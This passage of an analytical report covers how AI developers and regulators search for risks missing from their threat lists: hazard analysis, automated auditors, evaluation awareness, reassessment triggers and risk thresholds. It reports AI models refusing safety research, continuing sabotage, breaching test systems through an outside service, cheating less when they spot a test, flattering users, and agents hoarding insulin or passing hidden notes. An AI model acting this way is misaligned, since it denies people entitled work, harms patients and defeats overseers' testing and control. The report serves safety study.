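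Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of their risk management before the final training run, including writing scenarios and setting thresholds. Open-ended red teaming comes later because it needs a model to test. Findings then go through several rounds of triage, each more thorough than the last. In the early rounds, testers can use a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into branches. If a finding still looks serious, the company revises its threat models and changes its thresholds and required safeguards to match.

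Their example is a model that can take in very long texts. A company may have assumed that its model could help with biological weapons only by using what it learnt in training. If users can paste in many papers, the model can get the missing knowledge from them, and the company has to redo its assessment.

When SaferAI announced the framework, it gave the broader example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The technique made models substantially more capable in many areas at once. A company that had tested its model without it could have underestimated the model's capabilities in every domain on its list.

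Both examples make a model more dangerous in domains that companies already list, so a company that discovers one can rerun its existing tests. A tester who noticed that AI agents in hospitals were hoarding insulin would have no test to rerun, and would first have to persuade somebody that the behavior mattered.

### Searching on paper

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries also search for hazards on paper, by working through a system in a fixed order. One of their methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts treat an accident as a failure of control. Someone or something gives a wrong command, or gives the right one at the wrong time, even though every part may be working as designed. Applied to the agents that order medicines for hospitals, the method has four steps:

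1. The analysts list losses, which are outcomes nobody would accept, such as patients going without medicine. They then describe hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions, such as wholesalers holding too little insulin for the country's patients.
2. They draw who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A pharmacist instructs the agent, the agent sends orders to a wholesaler, and the wholesaler reports on deliveries.
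3. They take each command and ask how it could cause a hazard if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or continues for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each of these unsafe commands might happen.

In the third step, the command to order insulin might produce these answers.

| How the order could go wrong | What could follow |
|---|---|
| The agent places no order | Its own hospital runs out |
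| The agent orders six months' supply when a factory closes | Other hospitals run out |
| The agent orders only after its stock has gone | Patients wait for a delivery |
| The agent keeps placing large orders after the factory reopens | The shortage lasts longer than necessary |

The second row is the insulin shortage. The analysts ask why an agent would place such an order and find that both the agent and the pharmacist who approves the order can see their own hospital's stock but not the country's. A search for faulty parts would miss this problem because no part is faulty.

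The analysts find the shortage only if their diagram includes other hospitals. If they had drawn only one hospital and its supplier, they might have recorded the large order as a waste of money. STPA has the advantage of starting from losses, which are easier to list than their causes, but someone still has to decide what the system includes.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. Mylius included 14 people, teams, programs and other entities in the analysis, and found several unsafe versions of each command. In one, the team responsible for the agent is slow to shut it down after it tries to send data out. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of capability thresholds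 and tests. The company frameworks Mylius examined mentioned only unstructured methods, such as workshops and expert forecasts.

However, Mylius started with a threat model and a list of hazards, so the analysis looked for new causes of an already identified harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI more generally and reports that the method can detect possible sources of harm in how people develop an AI system and in how the system operates.

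There is some evidence from ordinary software that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made that judgement in hindsight, but the study took little work.

### Automated auditors

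People can read only so many transcripts, so researchers have started using language models to search for risks. Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, expands short instructions into long conversations with the model under test, then scores each transcript for how concerning and how bizarre it is. Scoring for strangeness lets testers find behaviour that nobody had described beforehand.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated investigator finds a behaviour it hasn't been told about. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. The investigator, also a language model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs on each version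 with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue plain text | About 35% |
| Chat and the same tool, with another model writing many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The text tool did better than chat only when it had the varied texts. Most of the improvement came on versions that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller on versions that had learnt from examples of the behaviour, and they largely disappeared when the researchers used a stronger method to train those versions not to confess. Nobody knows whether a behaviour that arose by accident would be more like one learnt from documents or one learnt from examples.

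Giving the investigator Petri's transcripts slightly lowered its overall success rate, even though it could still chat with the model. The investigator found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them, but it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs with them, compared with 60 without. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default instructions cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Petri is meant to find unexpected behaviour, but its search therefore still starts from a list that somebody wrote.

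The experiment was in some ways easier than a real search. The investigator could take for granted that there was something to find, whereas a company testing a new model cannot. All of the hidden behaviours also belonged to a single model. Questioning one hospital agent might never reveal the insulin shortage, because each agent's order is sensible on its own. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones may do better.

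Tests with a specific target can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in safety research. UK AISI also describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A company that kept only the scores from such tests would lose findings like these.

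### Learning from real use

Once a company releases a model, people use it in far more situations than testers could try. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said the model had also been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

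Before the release, some expert testers who had simply talked to the model warned OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed the testers' impression, and it went ahead. It later promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good. That promise was a considerable change, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had made measurability a condition for tracking a severe risk.

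Researchers had known about flattery for years, but OpenAI had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This change in use made flattery more dangerous than it had been a year before.

A company can also search records of how people use its model without deciding beforehand what to look for. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises conversations with Claude, groups similar ones and labels the groups for analysts to examine. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules, so staff checking conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

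The volume of records makes it hard to keep a search open-ended. When Anthropic scanned its transcripts for more incidents like its four break-ins, a filter for signs of internet access left only about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. If its search would find such a behaviour 35.5% of the time and never gives false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 14%. A search that succeeds 58% of the time would lower it to about 9.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure these success rates because they had planted the behaviours. For dangers that nobody has described, the rate is unknown, so it is hard to judge how much risk remains.

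A null result also depends on what was tested. After Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their four models, UK AISI tested whether newer models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The results are compatible because the models were different, but testing only whether models start sabotage would not have shown that some continue it. UK AISI urges caution about its results, partly because its tests cover only some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

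Automated auditors can share blind spots, just as human reviewers can. If a company uses its own model to audit that model's successor, both may classify the same odd behaviour as normal. Outside auditors can help, but only if the company gives them enough access.

In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat had roughly the same access as a member of the public, and the most successful tools needed more control over the model's input. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on those that had learnt from examples. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to those internal workings because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and evaluators who see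 only the text would not know.

### Models that recognise tests

A search may find nothing because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look better or worse.

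peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

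Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may be consistent with peralice's result, because the sentence about the benchmark also hinted at what it measured. Open-ended tests could be especially vulnerable to this effect, since they have no specific target and a model that tries to guess their purpose may easily guess wrong.

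UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates realistic working environments, to make tests harder to recognise. But a convincing copy of a company's systems takes far longer to build than a chat prompt, so testers with a fixed budget can try fewer situations, and the search depends more on guessing correctly where to look.

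## Triggers based on general capability or on surprise

Open-ended testing takes time and skilled staff, so a company can't do it every day and needs a rule for when to test again. The rule can't be based on a specific danger, because nobody has thought of the danger yet. A general-capability trigger requires a new risk assessment when overall capability, training compute or elapsed time passes a set amount. A surprise trigger requires one when a result falls outside a previously recorded forecast. An anomaly trigger requires one after unexplained behaviour, an incident or a near miss.

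A company could write such rules as follows. The details are invented.

| Trigger | Signal | Rule | What follows | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Score on a broad set of tests | The model scores at least 5 points more than the last one assessed | A new risk assessment before release | The board, with written reasons |
| Surprise | A test result and an earlier forecast | The result falls outside the forecast range | Testers look for the cause, and the release waits | The board, with written reasons |
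| Anomaly | A report from staff, users or monitoring software | Nobody can explain the behaviour within two days | The company stops the activity and investigates | The head of safety, but not the team running the activity |

If the team that wants to release a model can also waive the assessment, the trigger is only advisory. Under most actual rules, the company itself judges whether the signal has appeared.

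### Training compute in law

Training compute is the easiest signal to check, because a company can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run will need before it starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides and can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and has no procedure for requesting an exception.

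Both thresholds are in force. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a reporting requirement, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two thresholds determine which models the law covers. The largest models of late 2026 are almost certainly far above both, so the thresholds can't show that one of these models is a bigger step than the last.

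Compute thresholds also don't account for better training methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take only about 5.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting training operations also wouldn't have revealed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. The count also stays the same when users give a finished model new tools or let it compute for longer on each problem.

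### Effective compute and elapsed time

Anthropic tried to account for better methods by measuring "effective compute". Its May 2025 policy defines this by performance. If a model does as well on the relevant tasks as its predecessor would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute has grown fourfold. A company could achieve this by doubling actual compute and making its methods twice as efficient.

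In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It later changed the three-month interval to six. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The post also criticizes Anthropic for now promising only to test "routinely", and says a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been better.

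By May 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had grown fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could order an assessment in other cases. The policy included no provision for skipping one. After the assessment, the chief executive and the officer decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds.

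This was a fairly good general-capability trigger, and its numbers left less room for argument than a word like "significant". But Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on data relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, so its list of dangers still influenced what was measured, even though the trigger named none of them. A model that became much better at persuading people might have shown little change.

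The time limit had a different weakness. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure improvements made after the main training run. If the pace of progress doubles, six months brings as much improvement as a year did before.

Anthropic replaced the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so Anthropic has more discretion than before.

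### A trigger based on the pace of progress

Under the current policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet the threshold for automated AI research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if a company achieves that gain in one year. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

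This threshold works partly as a general-capability trigger because it depends on overall progress, whichever abilities are improving. If Anthropic decides that the threshold has been met, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions. Anthropic has also planned safeguards for this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems.

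The events of autumn 2026 show how much depends on who interprets the signal. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

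Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

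Anthropic may have made each of these judgements honestly. But an estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that a company could defend either answer. Starting the extra checks at 1.5 would have left more time to argue about the exact figure. Anthropic suggests in the policy that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

### Checks between full assessments

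Google DeepMind assesses every new frontier model before its first general release. For later versions, its framework provides for "material capability change assessments", which the company runs on various saved versions of a model after a round of post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text). Staff consider each version's origin, size, input types and scores on general tests. They may also run quick versions of the tests for listed dangers to confirm that the model is still below every level.

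A full assessment follows only if the company finds a material improvement that could undermine its case for accepting the risk. The company gives no figure for how large an improvement must be to count as material.

A version that was much better at some unlisted skill might well stand out in the general tests. But the next step could be a set of quick tests for hacking and weapons, and if the model passed them, the company would not have to look further. The check can also miss gains that don't come from new training, such as those from better supporting software than the testers used.

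The European Commission's code of practice offers the widest choice of signals. Measure 1.2 requires a company to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, compute used when the model runs, or the tools and access a model has. Depending on the results, it must then investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

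A company could therefore promise to test again whenever it lets a model compute ten times as long on each problem, or when its users double. But the code lists these signals only as examples. The company chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them to the AI Office. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's usual standards.

| Rule | Signal | Progress it can miss | Status in December 2026 |
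|---|---|---|---|
| EU and California compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Better methods, new tools, more computing at the time of use | In force |
| Anthropic's earlier rule | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Skills outside the chosen data, and fast gains within the six months | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's current rule | A "significantly more capable" model, or three to six months | Gains that Anthropic doesn't judge significant, until the next report | In force, voluntary |
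| Google DeepMind's capability-change check | Differences between versions of a model | New tools or more computing for an unchanged model | In force, voluntary |
| EU code, Measure 1.2 | Trigger points chosen by the company | Whatever the company leaves out of its trigger points | In force for companies that signed |

### Forecasts recorded before testing

A surprise trigger needs a forecast that nobody can adjust afterwards. Before the company tests a new model, its forecasters would write down a range for each result that they are 95% sure will contain it. They would give the ranges to somebody outside the team, who would compare them with the results. If a result fell outside its range, the company would delay the release until testers had looked for the cause.

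The argument for this rule is that a company accepts a model's risk partly because it thinks it understands the model. A large forecasting error is evidence that it doesn't, regardless of which danger it should worry about. An unexpectedly low score counts too, because the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy came close to a trigger based on surprise. It required testers to make informal forecasts of how much a model's test results would improve by the next round of testing, given further training and better ways of using the model. But the policy didn't say what would happen if a forecast was wrong, and Anthropic said it wanted to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them. The current list of what a Risk Report must contain doesn't include these forecasts.

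Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's current policy requires a new assessment solely because a result fell outside a recorded forecast, so a full surprise trigger remains only a proposal.

### An example using the Epoch Capabilities Index

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. The record at the time was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

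At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 4.3 months. Suppose a forecaster expected the next record three months after the last one. The trend would add 3.5 points, giving a forecast of 172.5, and the actual result would be 1.5 points above it. Whether this counts as a surprise depends on the range the forecaster had written down. The three months and the ranges below are invented.

| 95% range | Does 174 set off the trigger? | Interval score (lower is better) |
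|---|---|---|
| 171.5 to 173.5 | Yes | 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22 |
| 170.5 to 174.5 | No | 4 |
| 162.5 to 182.5 | No | 20 |

The last column scores such ranges by a standard method, which adds the width of the range to a penalty if the result falls outside it. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the range missed. In the long run, forecasters get the lowest scores, which are the best, by giving the range they believe. A very narrow range incurs the penalty too often, and the width of a very wide one raises the score every time.

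The starting point matters as well as the width. A record may already lie above the long-run trend, so a forecaster who adds 3.5 points to the last record may expect too much of the next model. Bot Mutiny describes a similar problem in METR's work, where the acceleration looked smaller when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

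A single index can also hide a jump in one skill. Suppose a company used the average of twenty tests, which is simpler than the Epoch index. If the model scored 40 points more than expected on one test and as expected on the rest, the average would be only two points above the forecast. The company would do better to forecast each test separately as well.

A record score on the index also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is equally impressive in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

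### False alarms

Making many separate forecasts raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company makes twenty independent forecasts with accurate 95% ranges, the chance that at least one result falls outside its range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if nothing unusual has happened. If only unexpectedly high scores count, the chance is still about 40%.

In practice, results on different tests tend to rise and fall together, which makes a false alarm less likely than this. But forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI test scores, so their 95% ranges may well miss more than 5% of the time.

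The company could widen each range to 99.75%, which would cut the chance of any false alarm across the twenty forecasts to about 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, each range would then be about 50% wider, and some real surprises would fall inside it. The company could instead keep the 95% ranges and act only when at least three results fall outside them. This would happen by chance about 7.5% of the time, but the company would then ignore a model with one astonishing result, which may be the best clue to an unlisted danger. It would do better to act on either one extreme miss or several ordinary ones, and accept a few more false alarms.

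### The forecasts required by the EU's code

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's code already requires companies to write down some forecasts. If a company has defined tiers for a risk (these are similar to capability levels), it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

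Suppose a company's best model is at the second tier for cyber attack, and the company estimates a 90% chance that none of its models will reach the third tier before 2028. If one does in early 2027, the AI Office can see that the company misjudged its own progress. The code also tells companies to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set a safety margin, so a poor forecasting record should lead to a larger margin.

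But no measure requires a new assessment when a forecast proves wrong. An official would have to argue that the error gave the company reasonable grounds to doubt its framework or its earlier conclusions. The forecasts also cover only risks that the company has already identified and given tiers, so they can show that a listed danger is arriving early but can't reveal one that the company has missed.

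Measures 7.2 and 7.6 together come closer to a surprise trigger. Under Measure 7.2, a company must state the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 lists the occurrence of such a condition as an example of a reason to update the report and repeat the full assessment. A company could write that its reasons depend on the model scoring below a certain figure on a general capability index, which would create a binding trigger not tied to a specific danger. But the code doesn't require a condition of this kind, and a company has little incentive to volunteer one.

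### Incidents, near misses and odd behaviour

Anomaly triggers are the best established in law, at least for events that have done harm. Companies that signed the EU's code must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved. They must also investigate the causes.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
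|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

This list is organised by harm and doesn't specify how the harm comes about. If AI agents at a hospital hoarded insulin and a patient died, the company would have to report it within ten days, even if nobody had considered medicine shortages a risk of AI.

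The code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Companies don't have to report each one separately, though a report on a serious incident must include any patterns of near misses that seem connected with it. A near miss can also lead a company to reassess its whole framework. Measure 1.3 requires such a review at least every 12 months, and sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own compliance, has been or will be materially undermined. The European Commission's examples are:

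- a change in how the company develops its models that would foreseeably make a risk unacceptable;
- serious incidents or near misses, involving its own or similar models, that probably indicate an unacceptable risk;
- a material change in the risks, for instance because safeguards have become weaker or a model has developed new capabilities or tendencies.

The code's mention of similar models is useful because a company doesn't have to wait for its own accident before reviewing its framework. After the attack on Hugging Face, every company running large groups of agents had a reason to ask whether its framework was adequate. The code's rule also covers tendencies, which makes it broader than Google DeepMind's check between versions, which considers only capability. If a group of agents learned from one another to cheat, that could trigger a review under the code even if the agents had gained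 no new capability.

However, an event counts as a near miss only if somebody recognises how it could have caused serious harm. If an agent orders six months' supply of insulin and a pharmacist cancels the order, staff can easily see what might have happened. If agents start leaving notes for each other in the stock database, and nobody knows why, staff may not see how this could lead to serious harm. A full anomaly trigger would cover the notes because they are unexplained. The code does not include such a trigger, and neither do the published frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

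Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restarted its tests although staff had already seen agents using a message board. A rule that no test may restart until somebody has explained the agents' behaviour would have made that observation a reason to keep the tests stopped.

Such a rule is harder to apply after release. If a model has a billion conversations a day and one in ten million is baffling, the company has 100 cases to investigate every day. It would have to choose among them, probably by looking for signs of familiar dangers, and could easily discard cases that point to unfamiliar ones. A practical rule might cover only behaviour that recurs, spreads between agents or crosses a boundary the company has set.

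Regulators are still working out how to use evidence from models' real-world use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office discussed with companies that had signed the code how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring after release and the assessment of systemic risks.

### What an alarm is worth

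A surprising result is not necessarily dangerous. The AI proofs of famous conjectures, for example, surprised many experts and harmed nobody. How seriously a company should take a trigger depends on how often it goes off for harmless models.

Suppose 2% of new models have a serious unlisted danger, and the trigger goes off for 80% of these but also for 64% of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.627), or about 2.5%, which is barely higher than before the alarm. With stricter ranges, the trigger might go off for only half of the dangerous models but just 5% of the harmless ones. An alarm would then raise the chance of danger from 2% to about 17%, which would justify delaying a release for a few weeks to investigate. A surprise trigger can therefore be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as it doesn't go off for most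 models.

Danger can also develop without surprise. If the best score on the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year, it will gain 42 points in three years without leaving the forecast range. A general-capability trigger with a fixed step would catch this growth because it measures the total change since the last assessment. Neither a surprise trigger nor a general-capability trigger would respond if a model stayed the same while more hospitals used it, so a company also needs a trigger based on use.

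Whether a result is surprising depends on whose forecast the company recorded. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, but Mowshowitz called it "what has been obviously happening". A company that wanted to set off the trigger less often could choose forecasters who consider almost any result plausible.

A company could also ask its forecasters for very wide ranges. This is easy to detect over many forecasts, because accurate 95% ranges should miss about five times in a hundred, and the chance of a hundred independent forecasts without a miss is only 0.6%. But a company may test only a few models a year, and a manager who mainly wants to avoid a delay will care little about a forecaster's score. Publishing the forecasts after each release would let outsiders see which ranges were too wide to be useful. The forecasters should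 also not report to the people responsible for the release.

### When the new assessment repeats the old list

All of these triggers determine only when a company reassesses its model. If the company then runs the same tests for the same dangers, it will probably find that the model is still below every level. This repetition is the most serious weakness of the existing rules. Google DeepMind's check between versions leads to another assessment against its listed levels, and Anthropic's earlier rule led to tests for its listed thresholds. Both can detect a listed danger that arrives early, but they do little to detect an unlisted one.

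The EU's code is better in this respect, because a full assessment starts by identifying risks again. But a company can keep its list of risks if it sees no reason to change it, and a score above the forecast doesn't show which risks to add.

A surprise at least gives testers a lead, because they can read the transcripts of the tasks the model unexpectedly solved to find out how it solved them. If it found the answers in a badly protected file, the test needs repairing, and the fact that the model looked there also deserves attention. If it used a method nobody knew it had, testers can try that method on other problems, including ones outside the listed domains. A general-capability trigger gives no such lead, so the company would have to follow it with open-ended testing or a new hazard analysis.

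A company could write into the rule that, after an alarm, people who had not drawn up the existing list would carry out the new search. The release would wait until they had either explained the result or told the board that they could not. An unexplained result would leave the board with a hard decision, since it would have reason to worry but no particular danger to guard against.

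## Estimating the risk that is not on the list

A company's board could decide how much total risk to take, and how much of that to set aside for hazards nobody has named, even without a particular danger to weigh. Collman and colleagues want companies to use a numerical estimate to do this.

### Limits on risk by any route

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. American aviation guidance, for example, allows at most one failure per billion flight-hours of the kind that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. An AI company might require that its models have less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Because that limit is defined by deaths, whatever their cause, it covers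 an insulin shortage or a railway attack as well as an engineered virus.

Some risk thresholds are narrower. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, but it still covers only those three dangers.

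A company with a broad risk limit still has to find out whether it has met that limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using models of the pathways from an AI system's capabilities to harm, similar to threat models. Ideally these would include every pathway, but Koessler and colleagues consider that extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so they would let companies begin with a few key scenarios. The estimate would then leave out some of the pathways that the limit covers. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the listed pathways add up to 0.7 in 100,000, the company has met the limit only if all the others add less than 0.3 in 100,000, which the calculation does not estimate.

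A clean record doesn't help much either. If a system runs for n years without a disaster, a standard rule of thumb puts the annual chance of one below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the annual chance is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 disaster-free years under unchanged conditions, but companies replace frontier models within months.

Because such estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They would also consult the risk thresholds directly, as one consideration among several, in case the capability thresholds are wrong. This is sensible, but a capability threshold set this way is still based on the scenarios that somebody has modelled.

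### Gaps in nuclear risk models

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete models for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they estimate how often each kind of accident would damage a reactor's core, and add up the results. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* how the NRC and plant operators should deal with what the models leave out. They call this "completeness uncertainty", and distinguish it from uncertainty about a model's numbers and about how well the model represents the plant.

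Some gaps in a risk assessment are known. An operator may never have modelled earthquakes, or may have left out fires started by earthquakes because it thought they added negligible risk. It may also have left out the effects of ageing equipment or of how the plant is organised, because engineers have not agreed on how to assess them.

Engineers can often bound the risk from a known gap in a model by making a deliberately pessimistic assumption instead of modelling the gap in detail. This is called a bounding analysis. Suppose a plant's model gives a core damage frequency of 20 in a million years but ignores earthquakes while the reactor is shut down. Strong earthquakes strike the site once in 10,000 years, and the reactor is shut down 2% of the time. If every strong earthquake during a shutdown damaged the core, the gap would add 0.0001 × 0.02 per year, or two in a million years. The operator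 can therefore conclude that the omission adds at most a tenth to the total without modelling what an earthquake would do to the plant.

An AI company could treat some of its deferred risks in the same way. If it knew that agents might hoard medicines but had no model of how they would do it, it could calculate the harm if every agent placed the largest order its software allows. But Drouin and colleagues note that this approach works only for gaps that analysts know exist. For unknown gaps, the NRC relies on protection outside the estimate, such as safety margins, and on monitoring and corrective action once a plant is running.

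An industry's accident record provides a rough check on what its risk models omit, because it includes accidents from every cause. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one per 10,000 reactor-years. The comparison is unfair to American plants, since only one of the five reactors was American and a single tsunami destroyed three. Still, an operator whose model predicted a far lower accident rate than the record shows would have to explain the difference. Frontier AI has no comparable record of severe accidents, so its risk models cannot be checked this way.

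### The safety margin in the EU's code

Measure 4.1 of the EU's code requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the mitigations. The code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

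All of these are ways of being wrong about a risk the company has identified. If it stops one tier short of the level it considers dangerous for cyber attack, it gains some protection against attacks that need similar skills, including a railway attack it never considered, but none against the insulin shortage.

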